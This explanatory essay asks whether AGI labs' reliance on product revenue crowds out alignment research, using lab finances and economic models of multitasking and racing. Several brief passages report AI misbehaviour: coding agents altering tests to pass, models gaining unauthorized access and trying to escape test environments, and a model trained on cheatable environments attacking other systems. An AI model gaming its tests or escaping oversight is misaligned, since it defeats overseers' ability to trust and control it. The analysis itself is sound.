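# Does Funding AGI Research Through Products Crowd Out Alignment Work?

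## How AGI labs came to pay for research with products

An AGI lab is a company whose stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. They sell their current models as chat assistants, coding tools and paid access for other companies' software. An intermediate product is a model or service that a lab sells before AGI exists and whose revenue helps pay for research toward AGI.

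Critics of funding AGI research through products fear that it crowds out alignment work. They argue that it changes how a lab uses its chips, its researchers and its leaders' time, so that the lab does less alignment work, or directs it less well, than if it had raised money in another feasible way. Defenders expect crowding in, where product money leads to more or better alignment work than the alternative would have.

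Alignment work is research meant to make AI systems, including future ones stronger than today's, pursue what their developers intend. Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour they can measure, which is rarely exactly what they want. A coding agent rewarded whenever a program passes its tests, for example, may learn to alter the tests instead of repairing the program. Finding a training method that avoids this is alignment work. An older concern is side effects, such as a household robot knocking over a vase because its instructions mentioned only the quickest way across the room. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, lists side effects among the subjects of an early paper by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and several colleagues. Alignment work also includes interpretability, in which researchers study a model's internal computations to learn why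 it gave an answer and whether it is pursuing something its developers did not intend.

Labs usually report on safety work, a wider category that includes alignment work as well as misuse safeguards, testing and monitoring. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent is safety work but not alignment work, because a lab would need it even if the model did exactly what its developers intended. Capability research is work that makes models able to do more.

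### What the money buys

Most of the money goes on compute, or processing power. Around 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's performance improved predictably with the size of the model, the amount of training data and the compute used to train it. Labs have been spending money to increase all three ever since.

The hardware is very expensive. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates in *The finances of AI* that a data center drawing one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, needs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers account for 60% of the total cost of ownership, and electricity for a modest share. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute,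 by Epoch AI's estimate.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic training data, basic research and similar work. This matters for crowding out alignment work because the compute needed for a final training run is close to fixed, while the lab chooses which experiments to run with the rest.

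Staff are also expensive, and OpenAI said it created a profit-making arm partly to attract them with "startup-like equity." But compute is the larger cost. It was Anthropic's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion, according to the company's prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

### Three claims on the same chips

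A lab's compute has three main uses. The first is inference, which means running finished models to answer customers' requests. The second is capability research, which includes the experiments and training runs that produce stronger models. The third is safety work, in which researchers train, test and probe models to learn how they behave.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and about four times as much, $9.7 billion, on computing and infrastructure for research and development, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Paying customers therefore do not appear to be crowding researchers off the machines. If products do displace alignment work at Anthropic, they probably do it inside the research budget, by influencing what the company chooses to research. Capability research and product development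 overlap there, since a training run that makes a model better at programming also improves a product the company will soon sell.

Outsiders seldom see how a lab divides its research compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, is an exception because compute allocation is one of the three things the company measured.

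### From donations to sales

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its backers, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Amazon Web Services, committed $1 billion, and OpenAI (2015) expected to spend "only a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. The founders wrote that research "free from financial obligations" could better focus on a positive human impact. A page on OpenAI's website from the nonprofit years described 60 full-time researchers and engineers working on the mission "regardless of the opportunities for selfish gain".

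In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) replaced the earlier estimate of cost, announcing that it would need to invest billions of dollars in compute and staff and had decided to grow much faster than planned. It set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control, in which the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. OpenAI then had about 100 employees, in three areas that it called capabilities, safety and policy. Products were not yet part of the plan. Its leaders believed they could do the most good by developing technology and "not commercial products", and they hoped to work out how investors would get their return "only once we've created safe AGI".

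Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, contrasted the deal with OpenAI's founding promise. That October, Vanian's *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (2019) called the same $1 billion "petty cash".

OpenAI released its first commercial product in June 2020, an API that let other companies' software send text to OpenAI's models and receive text back. Fifteen months earlier, the company had put off the question of how to earn returns until it had built AGI. OpenAI (2020) presented selling products as one way to secure "enough funding to succeed". The company released ChatGPT as a free preview in November 2022 and added a paid subscription within three months.

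DeepMind has also depended on product revenue, but for most of its history that revenue came from products it didn't build. Google bought the London company in 2014, and for years Google's advertising business paid for DeepMind's research, which produced little to sell. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, and the combined unit now builds Gemini, the family of models used in Google's own products.

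Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, with AI safety as its focus. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to weigh a stated purpose against shareholders' returns. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its filing to sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic sells its Claude models mainly to businesses, which pay by use.

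In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and Anthropic $16.96 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. These figures are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic counts what cloud companies sell on its behalf, while OpenAI excludes the partner's share of some such sales. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so its revenue covered less than half of its operating costs. Anthropic nearly broke even, with an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Anthropic's quarterly revenue had been $1.4 billion a year earlier.

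Investors supply the rest of the money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. Investors pay for expected sales, and Anthropic has relied on those expected sales to make about $895 billion in spending commitments by early November, most of it for compute. To meet these commitments, the company told investors in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." Many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. The commercial pressure on a lab therefore depends less on what its products earn today than on what they must earn to meet its commitments.

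### The argument in six premises

OpenAI's founders thought that financial obligations could misdirect research, and in 2019 the company was still warning of a competitive race that would "make it hard to prioritize safety". The argument that products crowd out alignment work builds on these worries and has six premises.

1. Products and alignment draw on the same scarce inputs. A chip that is answering a customer cannot run an alignment experiment in the same hour, and few people can lead either kind of work. Attention is scarce too. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that AI agents' hours outnumbered employees' by six to one in August, and that human attention had become the bottleneck.

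2. Rewards for measurable product progress pull those inputs toward it. Revenue comes with a number and a target. OpenAI's leaders could learn that a quarter was running nearly 20% below internal projections, a shortfall that EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported; no comparable figure exists for a shortfall in alignment. The pull may reach technical decisions. Epoch AI judged that "strong market pressures" probably led OpenAI to pass over a slower and more compute-hungry way of training GPT-5.

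3. Research with a long horizon and no customer loses that contest. A manager who postpones it loses no sales this year, and may never learn what the delay cost.

4. Alignment work is research of that kind. Much of its value concerns systems that nobody has built yet, and much of the benefit would go to people who never bought anything from the lab.

5. Growth in the total budget does not make good the loss. Products plainly enlarge the budget. The critic has to show that alignment work still ends up smaller than it would have been, or that it drifts toward the faults of today's chatbots and away from those of stronger successors. Some would add that product money brings those successors sooner and leaves less time to prepare.

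6. Another feasible source of money would have left alignment better off. The candidates include donors, governments, a parent company with profits from elsewhere, and investors willing to wait.

Someone can accept the first four premises and still reject the conclusion, because alignment work may get more money from a small share of a huge budget than from a large share of a small one. The last premise is easy to overlook because the word "feasible" rules out most of the funding a critic might want.

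### The case that products pay for alignment

The opposing view, that products help fund safety work, dates from the first product. OpenAI said in 2020 that selling access "helps us pay for our ongoing AI research, safety, and policy efforts". The sums are now large enough to make this a serious argument. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). At that rate, the $9.7 billion spent in the preceding half-year would have included about $580 million for safety, more than half of the total that OpenAI's founding donors pledged. One week is thin evidence, and safety work is broader than alignment work, but a critic who relies on the fifth premise has to address estimates like this one.

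Defenders also dispute the first premise, arguing that alignment researchers need strong models to study and that product revenue helps build them. A group funded by donations might spend all its time on alignment and still have only weak or outdated systems to experiment on. On this view, product and alignment teams share expensive models, and each would be worse off without the other.

Labs also learn from selling products. OpenAI opened its API to a limited group first, reviewed each application before it went live, and cut off customers who used it for harassment or spam. It expected to learn from working with partners what goes wrong when people use AI systems in the real world, and to use those lessons when deploying later systems. This is good evidence that products improve safeguards against misuse. It is less clear whether the lessons carry over to systems much stronger than today's,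 which are the main concern of alignment work.

One objection to the fourth premise is that customers want aligned agents too. A business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts or code wants the agent to follow instructions and report honestly on what it did. An agent that fakes its test results is both badly aligned and a bad product, so the seller has a commercial reason to pay to fix it. If enough alignment work also improves products in this way, rewards for product progress direct resources toward that work.

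Finally, defenders of product funding doubt that anyone else would have paid for the research. OpenAI tried donations and concluded within four years that it needed billions of dollars more. If it had stayed a small nonprofit, Google would still have had its advertising income and its own AI researchers, and OpenAI would have had less influence over how the technology developed. The alternative may therefore have been a product-funded lab that cares less about alignment. This argument depends on a guess about what rivals would have done, and labs that sell products have a financial incentive to make that guess.

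## What counts as crowding out

A claim that products crowd out alignment work is always partly a guess about what the same lab would have done with different funding. Economists faced the same problem earlier. When a government borrows heavily, interest rates may rise, and private firms may then invest less than they had planned. Economists call this crowding out, even in a year when private investment grows, so long as it would otherwise have grown more.

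Comparing a lab with its own past is therefore weak evidence about crowding out. A lab that does more alignment work after it starts selling products might have expanded that work anyway, and one that does less might otherwise have run out of money. The relevant comparison is with what would have happened without the products, which is open to dispute. An early funder of Anthropic, in a comment on *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most alternative worlds venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start. The funder was defending an investment and so was not neutral. But if the funder is right, Anthropic would probably have relied on products under those investors too, because venture capitalists also expect sales.

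### A lab that grows tenfold

Suppose donors fund a lab with 100 units of compute, which it divides between capability research and alignment. If products fund the lab instead, it has 1,000 units but uses 400 of them to serve customers. The donor-funded lab might also have grown, so suppose it would have reached 150 units, divided the same way.

| | Donors, 100 units | Donors, 150 units | Products, 1,000 units |
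|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Capability research | 80 | 120 | 560 |
| Alignment work | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Alignment as a share of research | 20% | 20% | 6.7% |
| Alignment per unit of capability research | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

If the measure is the amount of alignment work, products have crowded alignment in. The product-funded lab does twice as much alignment work as the original lab and a third more than the donor-funded lab with 150 units. This result depends on how much the donors would have given. With 200 units, their lab would have matched the product-funded one, and with more than that, it would have done more alignment work.

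Measured by share, products have crowded out alignment, because alignment has fallen from 20% of research to 6.7%. Most of the public figures are shares, including the 6% that EconoTimes reported for safety work at Anthropic. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* also estimates a share, using a language model to sort the labs' research outputs by title. A share of publications can fall merely because capability researchers start publishing more.

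Crowding out can also mean less alignment work per unit of capability progress. In the table, a rough version of this ratio, with compute as a proxy for progress, falls from 0.25 to 0.07.

Finally, products could change the direction of alignment work, which the table does not measure. Suppose the product-funded lab spends 25 of its 40 alignment units on questions its chatbot has raised, such as why it flatters users, and 15 on supervising systems stronger than today's. The lab of 150 units might have spent all 30 of its alignment units on stronger systems. The product-funded lab would then be doing more alignment work in total but half as much on stronger systems. Whether that is a loss depends on which questions matter more, and flattery could turn out to be an early form of a serious problem.

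Two effects work in opposite directions in this example. The budget effect is the change in alignment work that comes from having more total resources. If alignment had kept its 20% of all compute, growth from 150 to 1,000 units would have raised it from 30 units to 200. The substitution effect is the change in alignment's share when product work becomes more rewarding. Here the share drops from 20% to 4%, which cancels 160 of the 170 units gained. Half of those 160 units went to serving customers, and the lab wouldn't have had that compute without them. The other half went to capability research, and the lab could have spent it on alignment instead.

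Products may not have caused the whole drop, though. A lab with 1,000 donated units might also have put fewer than 200 into alignment because it couldn't find enough researchers to use them well.

### Keeping pace or finishing in time

If every new level of capability brings new alignment problems, alignment has to keep pace with capabilities, so the ratio between them is the measure to watch. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of safety benchmarks, uses "differential safety progress" to mean progress on safety properties relative to overall capabilities. This measures results, while the table compares compute, and the two ratios can differ a good deal.

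In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a lab that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Gan assumes diminishing returns. In the baseline, the pace of capability progress rises with the square root of the compute used, so 560 units, which is 4.7 times as much compute as 120 units, bring progress only about 2.2 times as fast. The product-funded lab then does 38% less alignment work per unit of capability progress than the lab of 150 units, while its ratio of alignment to capability compute is 71% lower. Products still crowd out alignment work, but by much less than it appears from the table.

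Alignment might instead need a fixed body of knowledge that works for any system once researchers have it. They would have to finish it before anyone builds a dangerous system, and capability research brings that date forward. The product-funded lab does more alignment work each year, 40 units against 30, but has less time. Suppose the donor-funded lab, with 150 units in total, would take ten years to build a dangerous system. By Gan's square-root rule, the product-funded lab would take about 4.6 years. By the time each builds one, the donor-funded lab would have done 300 unit-years of alignment work (a unit-year is one unit of compute used for a year) and the product-funded lab 185. If the necessary knowledge takes 150 unit-years, both labs finish in time and the product-funded one finishes first. If it takes 250, only the donor-funded lab finishes in time.

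The comparison changes again if a rival will build the dangerous system in four years whatever this lab does. By then the product-funded lab will have done 160 unit-years of alignment work and the donor-funded lab 120. So if the lab is behind its rivals, someone who thinks alignment needs a fixed body of knowledge should care most about the yearly amount of alignment work. If the lab is ahead, its own capability research shortens the time available, so the yearly amount is a poor guide to the total done in time.

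Alignment's share of compute could matter in its own right if learning took more compute as the lab's models grew. Experiments on larger models take more compute, so the same chips would run fewer of them each year. In Gan's baseline, safety knowledge accumulates according to safety's share of compute, not the amount. Gan's formula implies that a lab giving safety 4% of its compute, as the product-funded lab does, learns about 37% more slowly than a lab giving it 20%. The difference isn't larger because Gan assumes that much of the learning happens without dedicated compute.

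Gan also tries a variant in which learning speeds up as the lab's total compute grows. In this variant, the probability of catastrophe with no slowdown falls from 75% to 59%. Both figures describe an assumed scenario and are not forecasts, but the 16-point drop comes entirely from changing the assumption about how compute contributes to safety knowledge.

The ratio also has a weakness, because a lab can improve it by slowing capability research without learning anything about safety. In Gan's model, some of the danger builds up with every month a lab spends at a risky level of capability. A lab that moved compute out of capability research and learned nothing about safety would increase the total danger, because it would spend longer at each level.

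### Borderline work

All of these measures require someone to sort the lab's work into categories. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose rules for this and concede that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect metric. They want to slow AI progress by restricting the compute that goes to capabilities, so they would rather restrict some harmless work than leave capability research unrestricted. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, share this aim and count any work that advances capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety.

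That rule makes sense for a cap on capability research, but it can exaggerate crowding out. If 15 of the product-funded lab's 40 alignment units also improve its models' abilities, the rule counts 25 units of alignment and 575 of capability research. The ratio drops from 0.07 to 0.04, and the amount of alignment work falls below the donor-funded lab's 30 units. A fair comparison would also apply the rule to the donor-funded lab, which presumably did some dual-purpose work too. Weighting the work instead has a smaller effect. In one of Gan's variants, a unit of safety compute advances capabilities a fifth as much as a unit of capability research. All 40 alignment units would then add 8 to the 560, and the ratio would barely change.

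Training a chatbot to follow instructions is the hardest case to classify. It makes a model do what its developers intend, which is alignment by definition, but it also turns a text predictor into a product people will pay for. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a single team that works both on keeping future models helpful, honest and harmless and on "the ideal persona" for Claude, so counting the team's members would not separate alignment work from product work. It seems best to count instruction training as alignment work and then repeat the calculation without it. If the answer changes, the disagreement is about whether such training carries over to stronger systems, which compute figures cannot settle.

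A classifier that blocks misuse is easier to categorize, since it is only safety work. Because it runs on customers' requests, the compute it needs tends to grow with sales. In Dean and Larsen's illustrative breakdown of a lab's compute, safeguard classifiers take 4%, and research and development with minimal effects on capabilities takes another 4%. Adding the two would make the research look twice as large as it is.

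Some classifiers monitor the model instead of the customer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that blocks a model's attempts to escape a testing environment. The company built it after its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. This classifier catches misaligned behavior but doesn't make the model less inclined to it, so it also counts as safety work, not alignment work.

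A pre-release evaluation measures a danger without reducing it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates "safety progress", the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, from "risk evaluation", the ability to track and forecast how much risk a development involves. Most pre-release testing is risk evaluation. A lab that releases six models a year needs more of it than a lab that releases one, and can report much more safety work without having learned anything new about alignment. Testing becomes alignment research when someone uses the results to find out why a model misbehaved and tries a fix. Even then, better scores don't prove that the fix worked. *Safetywashing* warns that many safety properties are closely tied to general capabilities, so a lab can train a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. The study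 found it hard to predict which benchmarks avoid this problem, and recommended measuring it for each one.

If a lab moves an interpretability researcher to debugging a product but she keeps her job title, neither the amount nor the share of alignment work will appear to change, even though she now spends her days finding out why an app loses long documents instead of doing alignment work.

But debugging can be alignment work. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments, the practice tasks its models learn from, for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Later the company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. In simulations, that model showed a tendency to break out of its isolated test environment and attack other systems. Repairing the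 faulty environments was both product quality control and alignment work, because models were learning from the faults to pursue something their developers did not intend.

Staff can move away from products too. Anthropic temporarily reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Its product teams paused most new features. The company gave up real product work, but most of the benefit didn't go to alignment. Better security makes it harder to steal a model or for a model to escape, but it doesn't change the model's goals.

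### Work that moves elsewhere

If a lab drops an alignment project to work on products and a university takes the project up, products have crowded it out of the lab but not the field. A study of the lab's incentives should count the project as displaced. The effect on the danger from AI depends on whether the university can do the work as well, and often it can't, because it lacks the lab's chips and access to unreleased models.

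Counting only the alignment work done inside the lab can also hide a loss. Suppose the product-funded lab staffs its alignment team by hiring from universities, which then do 15 fewer units of alignment work. The lab does 40 units, but the field gains only 25, less than the 30 it would have gained from the donor-funded lab. Outside funding may also fail to increase the total amount of alignment work. If a charity pays for research that a lab would have funded itself, the lab can spend the savings on capabilities.

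Whether products crowd out a lab's alignment work is a separate question from whether the lab is safe overall. Besides safety progress and risk evaluation, Carlsmith lists "capability restraint", the ability to hold back development when safety requires it. Anthropic showed some restraint in the summer of 2026, when it paused its higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks. A pause like that can make a lab safer without adding to its alignment research. A lab that had never sold a product could also be very dangerous if it put all its compute into capability research, even though no product had crowded out its alignment work.

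## Why measurable product goals can displace research

The first two premises of the argument hold that products and alignment draw on the same scarce inputs, and that measurable rewards pull those inputs toward products. Economists have studied a similar problem in schools. Teachers paid according to their students' test scores may work harder, but they may also drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. One ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) cite her case in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which set out what became the standard model of a worker with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure.

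### One worker, two tasks

In the model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks that compete for the same effort. She can measure the results of one task, perhaps imperfectly, but cannot measure the results of the other at all. She pays a salary plus a bonus for each unit of measured output. The worker doesn't mind working up to a certain point, and within that limit he doesn't care which task he does.

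Suppose the worker is a researcher at an AI lab who is happy to work 40 hours a week. Improving a coding product is the measured task, and alignment is the unmeasured one. On a flat salary, he will divide his hours however his manager asks, say 20 to each. Now the manager adds a bonus for product results. Every hour he moves from alignment to the product earns him money and takes no extra effort, so he moves all 20. If he also works five extra hours for the bonus, the manager gets 45 hours of product work and no alignment work.

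A smaller bonus doesn't help, because in this version of the model any bonus has the same effect. Holmström and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who can check whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure how careful he is or how good his advice is. They prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, the homeowner's best choice is to pay a flat fee, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

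The result is this extreme because the worker can swap effort between the tasks one for one. Holmström and Milgrom also derive a formula for milder cases. If the employer can measure product results exactly, the best bonus per unit of product effort is

B₁ − d × B₂

where B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of product effort, B₂ is the value of one more unit of alignment effort, and d is the amount of alignment effort that each extra unit of product effort displaces. Suppose B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 3. If d is 0.2, the best bonus is 0.4, well below the full value of the product work. If d is 0.5, the best bonus is −0.5, so the employer would do better to penalize product work. Noise in the measurement moves the best bonus closer to zero, because a noisy bonus exposes the worker to risk.

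The first premise is that d is positive. If product work made alignment work easier for the same researcher, perhaps because he already knew the model he was studying, d would be negative and a product bonus would increase alignment work.

The evidence that Holmström and Milgrom cite comes from sales and fast food, not research. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no bonus tied to sales or profit. Their model can explain the difference. A franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value, so has a reason to protect it, but a salaried manager who was given a sales bonus might let it decline. Shares in an AI lab likewise give employees a stake in its long-term value. But much of the benefit of alignment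 would go to people who own no shares, so ownership corrects only part of the problem.

Another remedy is to put the measurable tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure tasks in another, with bonuses only for the first. A lab with a separate alignment team on fixed pay has done roughly this. The arrangement protects the researchers' hours but not their compute, because an executive above both teams still has to divide the chips between them. That executive answers to customers and investors, who reward product progress, and the lab can't cancel those rewards as it could cancel a bonus.

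Labs can also measure some alignment failures, such as a coding agent altering the tests it is supposed to pass. Rewarding progress on these failures would help, but by the same logic it would draw researchers away from problems in future systems, for which no tests exist yet.

### Pressure without a bonus

An organization can drift toward measurable work even if it pays no bonuses. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploitation, which refines what an organization already does, from exploration, which looks for new possibilities. The returns to exploration are less certain, arrive later and often appear in another part of the organization. An organization that repeats whatever worked recently will therefore get better at exploitation faster than at exploration, and each improvement makes further exploitation more rewarding. For example,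 a product team may see within days how a change to a chatbot affects usage, while a team studying how to supervise systems that don't exist yet may wait years to learn whether its method works.

March's distinction between exploration and exploitation only partly matches the one between product work and alignment work. Much capability research is exploration, and repairing a known fault in a chatbot's training is exploitation even when it is also alignment work. His argument gives more reason to expect alignment work to shift toward the faults of today's products than to shrink.

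Pressure from investors can also shift effort from research to products. Holmström (1988), in *Agency Costs and Innovation*, argues that large firms organize for production and marketing, with rules and supervision that discourage experiments. The paper adds that these firms become cautious and short-sighted because their past results determine the terms on which they can raise new capital. A start-up devoted to a single new product has less of this problem. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, then preparing to go public, faced pressure to keep offering better models to justify their valuations.

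Yet investors have also paid for years of capability research whose payoff was distant and uncertain. They seem willing to wait when the payoff is large and will belong to the company. If so, investors are reluctant to fund alignment less because its payoff is distant than because so much of the benefit goes to others.

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, ask when research should move from universities, where scientists choose their own questions, to firms, where managers choose for them. Estimates from new PhDs' job offers suggest that scientists accept 20% to 30% lower pay for the freedom to choose, but they may choose questions with little economic value.

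In their example, a drug will be worth $10 billion if ten successive stages of research all succeed. At the last stage, wages are trivial next to the payoff, so it is worth having a manager who keeps every scientist on the task. At the first stage, the chance that the other nine will also succeed may be one in a thousand, so completing it is worth only about $10 million. Saving on wages then matters more, so it may be better to leave the work to cheaper scientists who sometimes work on something else.

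A firm that takes over too early may also neglect other promising lines of research. Suppose one project is two stages from a payoff and a more basic one is five stages away. The basic project could be worth more at university wages but lose money at the firm's higher wages, so the firm would put all its scientists on the nearer one. In a further version of the model, managers direct scientists more closely as the payoff approaches. Aghion and colleagues note that 3M and Google reportedly let some employees spend a day a week on their own research. But a firm can withdraw that freedom when a project becomes valuable, which is why they think universities are still necessary.

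The part about wages fits AI labs poorly. Labs spend more on compute than on staff, so paying researchers less would save them relatively little, and universities can't supply the chips. The part about control fits better, and it implies that alignment researchers who chose their own questions in a lab's early years will get more direction from managers once the lab's products earn billions.

### A lab that divides its budget

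A small model shows how large the displacement could be. Suppose a lab's leader divides a fixed total between product work, p, which includes the capability research behind the products, and alignment work, a. The leader maximizes

R√p + V√a

where R is the value the leader places on product progress and V the value placed on alignment progress. The square roots represent diminishing returns, so that four times the resources bring twice the progress. The leader moves resources until the last unit is worth the same in both uses, which happens when R/(2√p) = V/(2√a). It follows that a/p = V²/R², and alignment's share of the total is V²/(R² + V²).

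If R equals V, alignment gets half. If products then become twice as rewarding, so that R = 2V, alignment's share falls to 20%. In a lab with 100 units, this substitution effect cuts alignment from 50 units to 20. The lab has to grow to 250 units before the budget effect brings alignment back to 50.

| R divided by V | Alignment's share | Growth in the total that restores the original amount |
|---|---|---|
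| 1 | 50% | None |
| 2 | 20% | 2.5 times |
| 3 | 10% | 5 times |
| 5 | 3.8% | 13 times |
| 10 | 1% | 50.5 times |

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If a lab's total budget grew that fast, its alignment budget would also grow unless R/V rose from 1 to more than 4.8.

The result depends on how quickly returns diminish. If progress rises with the logarithm of resources instead of the square root, returns diminish faster. Alignment then gets a third of the total when R = 2V, and the lab only has to grow to 1.5 times its original size. If progress rises with resources to the power of three quarters, returns diminish more slowly, alignment's share drops to 6%, and the lab has to grow to 8.5 times its original size.

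The model also leaves out any benefit that alignment brings to products. Suppose alignment progress helps products half as much as an equal amount of product progress does. Alignment's weight is then V + R/2, and with R = 2V alignment gets 50% of the total instead of 20%. Its share never falls below 20%, however large R becomes. This benefit protects only alignment work that improves the product, and how much it protects that work depends on how much customers will pay for the improvement.

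Dividing control of the budget can also change how much alignment gets. Suppose a product chief with R = 2V shares the 100 units with a research chief who values both kinds of progress equally. The product chief wants alignment to have 20 units, and the research chief wants it to have 50. If the research chief controls 30 units, she puts them all into alignment, the product chief puts the other 70 into products, and alignment gets 30. If she controls only 10, the product chief adds another 10, and alignment gets the same 20 it would have if he controlled the whole budget.

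Finally, the model assumes that more money can always buy more alignment work. But a lab with a bigger budget can buy chips more easily than it can hire people who can lead research. If the number of such people is fixed, there is no budget effect, and a lab with R = 2V assigns 20% of them to alignment no matter how much it earns.

### Pressure to be first

A lab with no customers, such as a secret government project, could still neglect alignment in order to reach AGI before its rivals. This race pressure is distinct from product pressure, which comes from customers and would affect even a lab with no competitors. RAND, a policy research organization, has modeled an international race to AGI in which the choice to accelerate depends on the advantage of moving first and the perceived risks.

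*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. When a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

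Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. For each small unit of safety that a team gives up, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. The team also adds to the risk of disaster, but this matters only if it wins, which has a probability of 1/n. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety.

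With μ and enmity (e) both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the probability of disaster is 50%, while with five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the probability to 60% for five teams and to zero for two. If two teams with full enmity learn their own capabilities, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. No team in this model earns anything from a product before the race ends.

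Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed, and the risk of an AGI catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an account by her university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

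In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also lower the risk of catastrophe, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources raise the risk. Product revenue might therefore make an industry of two labs safer but an industry of ten more dangerous.

Economists disagree about how readily firms would race toward a shared disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe would harm every competitor, so the harm cancels out when firms decide whether to race, and only the fear of coming second drives them. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, racing can persist when the risk is low, but not when it is high. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of moving first can lead firms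 to release AI too early, but that firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments.

Race pressure and product pressure overlap when the prize is a market. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs whose payoffs exclude what they earn from customers along the way, but whose prize for arriving early is commercial leadership. Three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research shares. Gan attributes most of the difference to the contest for the prize. But Gan assumed the 18 months and then fitted the strength of the contest so that labs would choose that speed, so the model cannot show how hard real labs are racing. It does show that labs can have a strong reason to hurry before they sell anything,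 and banning intermediate products would leave the prize in place.

Products can still make a race worse. Their revenue pays for faster development, and a launch shows rivals roughly how capable a lab is. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know about capabilities are never safer than teams that know nothing about them.

Products crowd out alignment work only to the extent that they reduce it further than the race between labs already has. If a donor-funded lab in the same race would have given alignment 10% of its research compute and a product-funded lab gives it 7%, products account for three percentage points of the reduction.

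### Owners and staff who value alignment

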